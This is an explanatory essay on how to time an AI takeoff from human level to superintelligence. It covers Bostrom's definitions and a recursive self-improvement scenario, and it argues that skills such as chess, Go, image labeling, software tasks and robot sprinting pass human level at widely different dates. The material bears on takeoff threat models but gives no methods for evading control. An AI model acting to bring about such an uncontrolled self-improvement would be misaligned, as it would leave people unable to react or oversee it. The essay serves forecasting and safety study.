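# Timing an AI takeoff when skills pass human level at different dates

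## What does it mean to time a takeoff from human level to superintelligence?

An artificial intelligence (AI) takeoff is the transition from AI at about human level to AI far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how quickly that transition happens. Researchers and governments care about takeoff speed because an AI that can do what people do may also be able to help design its successors, which could make the transition short.

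Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave the subject a chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The core idea already appears in his short 2009 essay for the website Edge, also titled *Superintelligence*. Bostrom (2009) wrote that human-level machine intelligence might be a couple of decades or whole centuries away, but that the further step to superintelligence would likely be much quicker. In one scenario, a machine improves its own design, the improved machine does the same with more skill, and radical superintelligence arrives within weeks or hours. So a person can believe that human-level AI is a century away and still expect a very fast takeoff once it comes. Forecasts of when the takeoff starts, which the field calls "timelines", don't determine how long it will last.

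### Bostrom's definition

The 2014 definition is easiest to understand as a graph showing the intellectual capability of the world's most advanced AI system at each moment. The curve rises across a set of horizontal lines, and the takeoff is the time it takes to get from one of those lines to another.

The lowest line is the human baseline, the intellectual capability of a representative adult with the information sources and technical aids available in developed countries. The takeoff begins when the curve roughly reaches this line. The next line up is the civilization baseline, the combined intellectual capability of all of humanity. The takeoff ends at strong superintelligence, a level vastly above that combined capability. Bostrom fixes the baselines at their levels at the time of the book, so later human progress does not move them.

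He sets a very high threshold for the end of takeoff. An AI could beat every living scientist at science and still fall short of it, if humanity working together could do better. Other writers set a lower threshold. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes superintelligence as a system more capable than large organizations of humans, rather than all of humanity. Bostrom's 2009 essay had used the best human brains, compared across every significant cognitive domain.

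Start lines vary too. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI at about human level. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted under human direction, defines it as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Expert surveys often use a later milestone, when machines outperform people at every task. A takeoff interval is the time between a chosen start line and a chosen end line, so its length depends on both choices.

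### The crossover

Somewhere on the climb the curve may pass a landmark that Bostrom calls the crossover, the point after which AI improves mainly through its own work and no longer mainly through the work of others on it. The crossover marks neither the start nor the end of the takeoff. It matters because Bostrom expects the curve to steepen there, for a reason he writes as a fraction:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

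Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. If both stay constant, as effort might with a fixed team of engineers, intelligence grows linearly. Once most of the effort comes from the system itself, effort rises with intelligence. If the two rise in proportion and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. Rising recalcitrance could cancel this acceleration. Bostrom thought recalcitrance was more likely to fall or hold steady around human level. He concluded that a takeoff would more likely last years or less than decades, though he did not rule out decades.

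A project must speed up much of its own work to reach a crossover. *Superintelligence 6*, a post from an online reading group on the book, uses Google as an example. Suppose the company makes its search engine 10 percent faster to use. If its staff spend about 0.5 percent of their working hours on searches, they save 0.05 percent of their time, and the next improvement comes about 1.0005 times as fast as the last, which is a weak feedback loop. If Google's products also fed its employees, drove their cars and organized their thoughts, and all of these got 10 percent better at once, the staff might become nearly 10 percent more productive, and Google would be at its crossover. *Superintelligence 6* is skeptical of Bostrom's case for a quick takeoff. It calls his most controversial step the assumption that either growth will explode before the crossover or the crossover will be close.

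Because the baselines are fixed, an AI could complete its takeoff, on a literal reading of the definition, before it reached the crossover. The takeoff's endpoint stays where it was in 2014. Whether AI has passed the crossover, however, depends on how much the outside world still contributes to its improvement, and the outside world keeps getting better tools.

### What the number is for

Bostrom sorts takeoffs into three classes by clock time. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. The classes are rough, since a takeoff of three weeks fits none of them. They matter because they indicate what people could do during the takeoff.

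A slow takeoff leaves time to try one approach, see it fail and try another. Universities can train new kinds of experts, and states that fear an arms race can negotiate treaties and work out how to enforce them. Most preparations made beforehand would become obsolete, because people would find better ones along the way. A moderate takeoff leaves time to respond, but mostly with existing tools. A government could apply its current security protocols or surveillance systems to the new problem and would have no time to build new ones. Bostrom also thought a project could keep a moderate takeoff secret while it happened, whereas news of a slow one would get out.

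In a fast takeoff, the outcome depends almost entirely on preparations already in place, and it could be settled before anyone notices anything unusual. At the slower end of this range, Bostrom allows for a simple action planned in advance, comparable to opening the briefcase that holds a president's nuclear codes.

The length of the interval is a stand-in for the time that people and institutions have to react, which is harder to measure. Sarma and colleagues reason in the same way about the approach to AGI, arguing that if AI becomes transformative before 2030, a yearly review will come too late to guide policy and governments will need indicators they can follow in real time. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, an online catalogue of the ways people use the word, notes that some critics would rather measure the work needed to align AI systems, that is, to make them pursue what people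 intend, than clock time. A year with thousands of people working on alignment is worth more than a year with a few dozen, but the amount of work is harder to measure than the number of years.

### Two silent assumptions

The graph gives a length for the takeoff only if two assumptions hold. Capability has to be a single quantity, since the graph has only one vertical axis. That quantity also has to cross each line only once, so that, for example, AI reaches human level on a particular day and never falls back below it. Bostrom doesn't argue for either assumption when he defines takeoff.

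He knew he was simplifying. He introduces the graph as a schematic that omits complications, and he calls the equation merely qualitative until somebody specifies how to quantify intelligence. In an endnote, he concedes that a system may reach a baseline gradually, over an interval. In another, to a later drawing in the same chapter, he grants that ability could be plotted as a profile in many dimensions instead of a height on one. But the three classes need a start date and an end date, and he offers no way to get either from such a profile.

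*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast developers should let AI advance, still measures capability on a single axis, an index that runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at its end. Meanwhile, in the podcast interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord says that assuming capabilities arrive together is a common mistake in thinking about AI forecasts.

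### The human date and the superhuman date

Both assumptions are fairly safe for a single skill. A skill's human date is when AI first matches the chosen human standard in it, and its superhuman date is when AI first far exceeds the best people in it.

Arithmetic has already gone through its whole takeoff interval. It is easy to measure, by sums per hour and errors per hundred sums, and a sensible human standard is a trained clerk with pencil and paper. Mechanical calculators met that standard before anyone had built an electronic computer. The human-level date would be a little earlier if the standard were an ordinary adult and a little later if it were a champion at mental calculation, but it is long past in every case. The superhuman date falls in the 1940s, when electronic computers could do thousands of additions a second, and people have never regained the lead. Few people would call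 those machines AI today, but the date depends on how well a machine performs the skill, whatever method it uses.

Each of these dates is set by the best machine at that skill, whatever else it can do, so a list of human dates may draw on a different machine for every skill. Bostrom's curve follows one system, the most advanced in the world. The difference hardly matters for arithmetic. Some chatbots got long multiplications wrong decades after arithmetic's superhuman date, but a chatbot can use a calculator. It matters more for skills that a system cannot get so easily from another machine.

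And nobody thinks that AI as a whole took off in the 1940s.

### Many skills, many dates

Progress has differed from skill to skill. *Superintelligence Reading Group—Section 1*, on the opening chapter of Bostrom's book, notes that board games, which people find intellectually demanding, had at the time turned out to be easy for machines, while identifying objects, which people do without effort, had turned out to be hard. When some of a system's skills are far above human level and others are below it, the system has an uneven profile, which writers on AI often call "jagged" because a bar chart of the skills would have a jagged outline.

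When AI skills reach human level at different dates, the length of the takeoff depends on which dates are used to measure it. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are only two skills, calculation and household repair. AI reaches human level at calculation in year 0 and is far beyond the best people by year 5. It reaches human level at repair in year 20 and is far beyond the best people by year 22. Measured from the first human-level date to the last superhuman date, the takeoff took 22 years, which is slow on Bostrom's scale. Measured from the last human-level date to the last superhuman date, it took two years, which is moderate. Measured from the last human-level date to the first superhuman date, it took minus 15 years. The length of a takeoff is supposed to measure people's chances to react, but those chances were the same in all three cases.

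Writers on takeoff have dealt with skills passing human level at different dates in four ways. Some combine the levels of many skills into one score and set the thresholds for human level and superintelligence on that score. Others count AI as human-level only when its weakest skill reaches the human standard.

Another response is to time only the skills that matter most. Bostrom leans this way when he remarks in a note that a very fast system able to do everything people do except dance a mazurka would still count as superintelligent, because he is interested in abilities with economic or strategic importance. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, starts its takeoff period when an AI fully automates one skill, software engineering, and ends it when an AI dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* reports the group's estimate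 for that period as 1.5 years if developers go at full speed and no regulation slows them.

The last response is to stop defining takeoff by human level and measure something else, such as how quickly world output doubles or AI's share of economic activity grows.

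## How far apart in time do AI skills pass human level?

The example of calculation and household repair used invented figures, in which the two skills passed human level 20 years apart. If real skills passed it within a year or two of each other, the choice of date would hardly matter.

AI Impacts, a research project that gathers evidence on how AI develops, looked for two dates for each of several real skills, the date a machine first did as well as a human beginner and the date one first did better than the best person. The human range is the stretch of ability between those two levels, and the crossing time is the number of years machines took to get through it. A beginner's level is about the lowest human standard anyone would choose, so the date machines entered the range is the earliest plausible human date. The date they passed the best person is somewhat before the superhuman date,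 because a superhuman machine must be far ahead of that person.

### Chess, Go and draughts

Chess gives the cleanest measurement, because players have numerical ratings. Under the Elo system the gap between two ratings predicts how the players will do against each other. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$, then A's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

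$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Chess programs took about 49 years to cross the range of human skill, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The range runs from a rating of about 800, for a beginner, to 2882, the highest human rating on record, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. Machines entered it by 1957, the year of the first complete chess program. They passed the best human rating to date in 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902 and the human record was Garry Kasparov's 2851.

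The start date is shaky because it comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it. Another unsourced graph shows a machine rated above 1000 by about 1950. AI Impacts used the later date, which shortens the estimated crossing. The end date is firmer, though most people would probably name 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov. AI Impacts prefers 2006 because winning one match does not prove a higher rating.

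Rybka's lead of 51 points over Kasparov works out, on the formula, to an expected score of about 57 percent, which is ahead but not far ahead. By July 2020 the best program had a rating of 3558, and against Carlsen at his peak the formula gives it 98 percent. The superhuman date for chess therefore falls somewhere in those fourteen years, depending on what "far" means. (The machine ratings and the human ratings also come from separate pools of players, so the comparison is rough.)

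Machines took more than 30 years to go from beginner to top human level at Go. Early Go programs seldom entered human tournaments and so had no ratings. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) therefore estimates the start date from informed guesses by a successful program's author and a Go wiki, which suggest that machines were better than beginners by 1987. The end date is May 2017, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in a three-game match.

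Three games is a small sample, so Grace adds an argument. In October 2017 DeepMind had a newer version that beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. If the May version would have won only 11 percent of a long series against Ke, its odds against him would be 11 to 89. The newer version's odds against the May version were 89 to 11, and multiplying the two gives even odds between the newer version and Ke. If the May version would have won more than 11 percent, the newer version is the favorite. The multiplication assumes, as the Elo formula does, that strength against one opponent carries over to another. That assumption may be less reliable for a program that learned only by playing itself, but the margin looks large enough to allow for some error.

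The dates for draughts, or checkers, are less certain at both ends. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* puts the start of the crossing at about 1956, when the computer scientist Arthur Samuel demonstrated a draughts program on television. Nobody recorded how well it played, and part of the evidence for that date is that IBM's president correctly predicted a demonstration to shareholders would raise the share price by fifteen points. The program had passed beginner level by 1962, when it had beaten a man who became a state champion four years later.

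The draughts program Chinook became world champion in 1994 after six draws with Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had pancreatic cancer. Chinook never beat him, but if a draw with the champion is good enough, the crossing took about 38 years. A stricter judge could put the end of the crossing at 2007, after 51 years, when researchers worked out a way of playing from the starting position that cannot lose. Even a perfect machine can only draw with a person who makes no mistakes, which limits how far a machine can surpass the best people at draughts.

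### StarCraft

StarCraft is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight each other in real time. Korzekwa (2020) estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* that AI took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level. That period runs from the game's release in 1998 to December 2018, when DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a strong professional, five games to none.

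The start and end dates are both less certain than those for chess. The 1998 date comes from private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs, and it concerns the original game, while AlphaStar played the sequel, StarCraft II. AlphaStar's win over MaNa did not show that it was better than the best player, because MaNa had finished about thirteenth in that year's championship circuit.

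It is also unclear what skill the matches measured. AlphaStar received a list of the units on the map and gave commands directly, without having to watch a screen or aim a mouse. DeepMind limited how fast it could act, and the raw counts look fair, since in one game MaNa averaged 270 actions a minute and AlphaStar 180. But *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) found that MaNa's bursts came early in the game and consisted mostly of switching between groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar's came during combat, where every command mattered.

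Korzekwa then measured bursts of speed in 15 games between human professionals. In combat the players mostly peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute, and he could not say with confidence that anyone exceeded 400 to 450. AlphaStar's lowest peak in a game it won against MaNa was just under 500. He concludes that AlphaStar probably won through speed, but warns that this is harder to prove than AlphaStar's critics thought. AlphaStar could also see the whole map at once. When DeepMind made a version that had to move its view around as people do, MaNa beat it, although that version had trained for only half as long.

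DeepMind later ran a fairer test. According to Gamepressure's *AI Among Top StarCraft 2 Players*, it limited AlphaStar to 22 actions every five seconds, made it move the camera, and entered it against ordinary players online, where it outperformed 99.8 percent of them. That limit is 264 actions a minute, well inside the range Korzekwa found for professionals in combat. Jon Dodge, an AI researcher at Oregon State University, told Scientific American that he had not expected AI to be essentially superhuman at the game so soon. But the remaining 0.2 percent includes the best player in the world, so we have a fairly good date for when AI reached professional level at StarCraft but no good date for when it passed the best player.

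### Photographs and eye scans

Labeling photographs has the shortest crossing time in the set, at three years. The test is ImageNet, a large collection of pictures that each belong to one of a thousand categories. A contestant makes five guesses per picture and scores a point if any of them is right. Five people from the researchers' own circle took the test for AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), and their median error rate was 19 percent. AI Impacts dates the start of the crossing to 2012, when a program called AlexNet reached an error rate of 15.3 percent. It dates the end to 2015, when a team led by Kaiming He reported 4.5 percent, against 5.1 percent for the best careful human score that AI Impacts could find.

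Five friends with no time limit are a thin sample of humanity, and the best of them made only 11 percent errors, which AlexNet would not have beaten. The human score at the top is also a single person's: two people had trained themselves on the categories, and AI Impacts used the better one. That person labeled 1,500 pictures. Chance alone gives an error rate measured on 1,500 pictures a margin of nearly 0.6 percentage points, about the same size as the machine's lead. (The machine's figure came from a different batch of pictures, too.)

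Karlsson, in *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition*, doubts that machines have crossed the human range. People lose points on ImageNet largely because they don't know the names of dog breeds. Machines get more of the breeds right but sometimes mistake a dog for a rug. Karlsson cites a later study that allowed several correct labels per picture and separated the fine categories from the coarse ones. The median person then scored 99 percent and the best model 95. The date when machines passed people therefore depends on which skill is meant, and the contest's organizers cared about both. 2015 is too early for knowing what is in a photograph but may be right for sorting pictures into a thousand official categories.

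The same problem arises within a medical test, the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy (damage to the back of the eye from high blood sugar) from pictures. Doctors' accuracy is measured by sensitivity, the share of diseased eyes they catch, and specificity, the share of healthy eyes they correctly clear. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* takes the average of 14 eye doctors, 82 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity, as expert level. The earliest automatic system she found, from 1996, was above that level on sensitivity, at 88.4 percent, but below it on specificity, at 83.5 percent. The same was true of Google's system of late 2016, which had 97.5 percent sensitivity and 93.4 percent specificity.

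| System | Diseased eyes caught | Healthy eyes cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 eye doctors | 82% | 95% |
| First algorithm, 1996 | 88.4% | 83.5% |
| Google's algorithm, 2016 | 97.5% | 93.4% |

Johnson concludes that machines went from just below expert level to slightly above it in about ten years, though the two dates she gives are twenty years apart. Machines were already better than the average expert in 1996 on sensitivity, the percentage of diseased eyes detected. The 2016 system was still a little worse than the average doctor at recognizing healthy eyes, but it was comfortably ahead on the sum of the two percentages. So even one narrow skill can have several dates for passing human level if it takes two numbers to measure.

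The record for eye scans also has no beginner score, because nobody asks untrained people to diagnose retinopathy. This gap is common. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that grew out of an AI Impacts prompt, set out to time AI's progress from beginner to expert level on several tasks, but changed direction partly because researchers test some programs only against experts.

### Reading and remembering

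There are few careful published comparisons of AI and human reading speed and recall, perhaps because the result was never in doubt. *State-of-the-art AI capabilities vs humans*, a list that the campaign group PauseAI last updated in September 2024, credits Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with reading a whole book in 30 seconds, and with reading and remembering 99 percent of 7 million words. A person who reads 250 words a minute needs six hours for a 90,000-word book, so the model is several hundred times faster.

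The memory comparison is worse than the speed comparison. The list compares the 7 million words with the seven or so items a person can hold in mind at once, but the model is doing something closer to what a person does when looking things up in a text in front of them. The list gives no method and no date for when either skill entered the human range, though it does support a claim that both were past human level by 2024.

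### Software tasks that take hours or weeks

Games and picture tests take seconds or hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) set out the time horizon, a measure that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses to compare AI with people on longer work. METR times people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has AI models attempt the same tasks and fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the time a task took people. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the fitted chance of success is 50 percent, and the 80 percent horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80 percent.

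When METR first measured GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, its 50 percent horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80 percent horizon only 25 minutes (tdo 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong). In November 2026 METR published an update with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

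Getting a human date from a time horizon requires choosing a task length and a success rate. At a 50 percent success rate, the human date was 2025 for two-hour tasks and 2026 for week-long tasks, and it has not yet arrived for projects of several months. The success rate matters almost as much as the length. GPT-5's 50 percent horizon was about 5.5 times its 80 percent horizon, a gap of roughly two and a half doublings. If horizons double every four months, requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 percent makes every human date about ten months later.

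The human times are less certain than the chart suggests. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) points out that METR averages only the times of people who succeeded, and used a rule of thumb for tasks where nobody did. Counting the failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changes by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

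A 2.3-fold error is bad for measuring the horizon of any one model, but it shifts the estimated date by only four to five months, because a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings. Skill at these tasks is growing so fast that a poor measurement of its level still gives a decent estimate of the date. The date for a week-long task is probably better known than the date when draughts programs could first beat a beginner.

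ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, which could also change the doubling time.

A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans also adds more difficulty for AI at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose with length. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Extrapolating the trend to month-long projects requires assuming that the relationship between length and difficulty doesn't change in a similar way for longer tasks.

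Longer tasks also weaken the human comparison. A test can't measure a horizon much beyond its longest tasks, so METR has to keep adding longer ones, and paying people to spend weeks on each is expensive. In the update, METR estimated how long the new tasks would take people. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

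### Software work outside the test

OpenAI's figures on its own staff's work point to much later dates. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, reports that OpenAI's coding agents now complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13. If agents fail half or more of the shorter tasks, their 50 percent horizon on this work is around three hours or less, compared with something like forty hours on METR's tests.

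Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the gap between test results and real work comes from how the tests are designed. METR and other testers need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and such tasks are tidier than real work. Naam also finds that the gap is growing. Between June and October, the time horizon at 80 percent success on OpenAI's real work grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

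His argument about tidiness seems right, but OpenAI's figures also have a weakness. As the models improved, staff may have given them harder jobs, and OpenAI itself warns that the mix of tasks may have changed. That would hold down the success rate even as the models got better. METR avoids this problem by using a fixed set of tasks. Neither source is enough to settle how long a real-world task AI can handle, and a reasonable range for late 2026 is a few hours to a week.

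The same OpenAI figures show how uneven a single kind of agent can be, even within technical work at one company. Its agents succeeded in 79 percent of jobs monitoring a model's training and 72 percent of jobs answering technical questions, but in 25 percent of jobs writing code for running models and 29 percent of jobs building the environments in which models are trained and tested.

### Judgment, and mathematics

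AI is still behind on tasks that a computer can't grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tasks of this kind from METR's November update. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR's own staff set the standard in the test-design task, and they know what they need and may be hard to please. The failure there therefore shows that AI has not reached an expert's standard, but it is little evidence about whether AI could beat a beginner.

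In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capability, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. One employer's standard is narrow, but it is a more natural definition of "human level" than most tests offer.

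Computers can check much of mathematics, and Newsroom America lists it with coding among the fields where training has brought the biggest gains. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a newsletter post of November 2026, Zvi mentions in passing a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, produced with Anthropic's model Claude. Mathematicians have failed to prove the hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, since 1859. Zvi had not yet examined the proof. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the real problem. If the proof holds up, a machine will have helped do something no mathematician had managed, which is a stronger comparison with humans than any rating. But it would be only one problem, and proving someone else's conjecture doesn't test whether a machine can choose which questions are worth asking,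 as mathematicians also do.

### Running, jumping and picking up beans

In August 2026, more than 2,000 humanoid robots competed at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. One of them, Tiangong Ultra, ran 100 meters in 8.64 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58. Gil (2026), in *The Robots Beat Usain Bolt, Then Met Their Match*, reports that two robots beat Bolt's time, but that robots struggled to pick up beans with tweezers or open a jar.

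Within one week, at one event, a robot ran 100 meters in 8.64 seconds, faster than any person ever has, while robots struggled to open jars, which nearly every adult can do easily. The evidence on handwork is only a journalist's description, with no times or scores to compare with people's.

The robot's sprint time can be compared precisely with Usain Bolt's, but sport scientists in AsiaOne's *China's record robotic strides show the limits of human speed* (2026) say that the robot did not run like him or any other human. A motorcycle would also beat Bolt without running like him. The record was the best of several runs, and engineers spent days repairing battered robots between races. Hindustan Times' *What the robots are telling us* mentions one robot that lost a leg in mid-sprint and another that ran into a wall. It also warns against treating a robot's standing high jump of 2.88 meters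 as a record. The human record of 2.45 meters allows a run-up, so the two are different events.

According to the same article, robots could act on their own in the track events, football, gymnastics and table tennis, while people could steer them by remote control in some other settings. A steered robot that opens a jar shows how good its hands are, but the skill belongs partly to the person steering.

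In The Straits Times' *After outrunning Usain Bolt, China’s robot champion races towards real-world work*, Jack Guo, who leads the development of Tiangong Ultra, compares today's humanoids to the earliest cars. He says that making the body stable and reliable comes first and that the AI for complex independent tasks will take longer. He does not claim that the sprint shows general ability. Robots from the center where he works have put boxes of 8 to 12 kilograms on shelves at an engine factory, in a trial the factory called early-stage exploration.

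### The record in one table

The table is current as of the end of November 2026. "Not arrived" means the date has not come, and "not measured" means it may have passed without anyone measuring it.

| Skill | Entered the human range | Passed the best people | Crossing time | Human comparison and its weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | About 1956 | About 1994 | About 38 years | Six draws with the champion, no wins (AI Impacts) |
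| Chess | By 1957 | 2006 | About 49 years | Ratings; the start comes from an unsourced graph (AI Impacts) |
| Go | By 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 years | Three games against the top player; the start rests on guesses (Grace) |
| StarCraft | About 1998 | Not shown | About 21 years to high professional level | One professional, whom AlphaStar may have beaten through speed (Korzekwa) |
| Labeling photographs | 2012 | 2015, in dispute | 3 years | Five friends and one trained annotator (AI Impacts) |
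| Diagnosing eye scans | Not measured; near expert level in 1996 | Not shown; about level with experts in 2016 | About 20 years, near the top of the range only | Average of 14 doctors, with no beginners (Johnson) |
| Reading speed and recall | Not measured | By 2024 | Not measured | A campaign group's list, with no method (PauseAI) |
| Software tasks that a computer can mark | 2025 for two-hour tasks, 2026 for week-long ones, at 50% success | Not measured; projects of months not arrived | Not measured | Timed experts on shorter tasks, estimates on longer ones (ErnestScribbler) |
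| Designing useful AI tests | Not arrived at expert standard | Not arrived | None yet | Opinion of METR's own staff (Newsroom America) |
| Real tasks at a research institute | Not arrived at employee standard | Not arrived | None yet | One employer's standard (Hong) |
| Research mathematics | Not measured | Unsettled | Not measured | One claimed proof of an open problem (Zvi) |
| 100-meter sprint | Not measured | August 2026 | Not measured | The world record, against a very different body (AsiaOne) |
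| Fine handwork | Not arrived | Not arrived | None yet | A journalist's description, with no scores (Gil) |

### Reading the record

The crossing time for a single skill can often be measured, though usually only to within several years. Measurement works best for a skill with a numerical score and many competitors, such as chess. The measurements for draughts and Go are good enough to be useful. For labeling photographs, one could argue that the crossing never happened, and StarCraft and eye scans each lack one end of the interval. So three of the six skills AI Impacts studied have a crossing time that most people could accept.

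The spread between skills is much larger than these errors. Even if every doubtful date moved in whichever direction brings the skills closer together, the first and last would be at least 20 years apart. The date for draughts could move from 1994 to 2007, and chess would stay at 2006, but Go would still be at 2017. AI would still not have passed human level at fine handwork, so the gap is still growing.

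The differences in crossing time, from 3 years to 49, are real but harder to interpret because some human ranges are wider than others. Millions of people play chess, some of them study it from childhood, and the best are far better than beginners. Nobody spends their life sorting photographs into a thousand categories, so the top of that range is one diligent annotator. If people competed at it as they do at chess, the top would be higher and the crossing would have taken longer. Some of the gap between 3 and 49 years therefore comes from how much time people spend on each skill.

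The list also leaves out the slowest cases, because a skill gets a crossing time only after machines have finished crossing. A prediction from the six AI Impacts skills that fine handwork will take about 30 years from the day robots match a clumsy beginner could therefore be too short. The sample also consists largely of games, which researchers chose partly because they are easy to score.

As in the invented example, the real dates give the takeoff a negative length. According to AI Impacts, a machine passed the best chess player in 2006, but no machine could label photographs as well as an untrained person until 2012. Measured from when the last skill enters the human range to when the first skill leaves it, the takeoff lasted minus six years. If handwork is included, the figure becomes more negative each year until machines enter the human range at it.

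## Why is there no single date at which AI reaches human level?

The dates for chess and photographs are reasonable, but they gave a takeoff length of minus six years. The problem is the phrase "reaches human level", which has a fairly clear meaning for one skill but several competing meanings for a set of skills that arrive decades apart.

### An AI with every human skill

Katja Grace argued in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (2015) that if an AI's skills improve independently and at different rates, the faster ones will have had years to pull ahead by the time the slowest reaches human level. An AI with the full set of human skills would therefore be far better than people at many of them. For example, a "human-level" AI built in 2015 would have been much better than people at arithmetic. The phrase "human-level" suggests a machine that competes with people on an even footing, but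 Grace thought it should suggest one that is at least as good as a person in every way, which most people would call extremely superhuman.

When Baumann wrote *A framework for thinking about AI timelines*, machines were already superhuman at chess and Go but tended to lack common sense. He expects AI to keep differing from people in speed, reliability, bandwidth and ease of copying. Unless the two kinds of intelligence become much more alike, an AI that has just matched people at every intellectual task will already far surpass them in most domains, because its weakest skill is the last to reach human level. He concludes that "human-level AI" marks the end of the transition to powerful AI, not its beginning. He would rather time the growth of AI's share of the economy.

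His conclusion is a little too strong under the definition he is criticizing. As he describes it, the transition ends when AI is vastly superior at any intellectual task. Once the weakest skill reaches human level, it still has to go from ordinary to far beyond the best people. He has shown only that most of the transition is over by then, measured by the number of skills.

Whether counting skills is the right way to time a takeoff depends on which skill reaches human level last. If it is writing limericks, very little changes when AI learns to do it. But if it is keeping a complicated project on course for a year, an AI without that skill might have been able to do little on its own, even with superhuman chess, recall and arithmetic. The day it reached human level at that skill would then look much more like the beginning of a takeoff. Baumann's argument works only if the weakest skill is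 fairly unimportant to the others, and he gives no reason to think it will be.

*The Problem*, an essay on the danger of superintelligence, predicts that weak AIs will have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills and that strong ones will fall well outside the human range. One reason is that AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists, because developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips. If that's right, there may never be an AI that most people would describe as roughly equal to a person.

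### One skill can have several dates

The phrase is also vague within a single skill, for reasons that have nothing to do with uneven progress.

One reason is cost. Grace pointed out that people use "human-level AI" both for a machine that can do what a person does at any price and for one that can do it at the price of a person. The first could arrive years before the second, and she thought the first should arguably be much less exciting economically. Suppose, for illustration, that a machine's work costs a thousand times a person's wage when it first matches the person, and that this cost halves every year. The two dates would then be about ten years apart. An employer would care only about the later date, but a government that wanted a few dozen extra weapons designers might pay the higher price.

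Another reason is that the date depends on which person AI is compared with. *Taboo "human-level intelligence"*, a forum post, recommends dropping the term, partly because human ability covers such a wide range. One commenter took it to mean the average person, and another took it to mean anything from the 10th percentile of human ability up to the best. The post's author replied that the halfway point isn't special, since being smarter than 50 percent of humanity seems no more of a jump than passing an IQ of 95, 107 or 126. If human level instead means being the best at everything, no human has it. One commenter, a physics graduate of a leading research university, wasn't confident of passing the test in a forecasting question about human and machine intelligence reaching parity by 2040.

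Bostrom stipulates a representative adult as the standard for human level, which is reasonable for a definition. But the choice of person greatly affects the date. In chess, programs reached the level of a beginner decades before they reached that of the champion.

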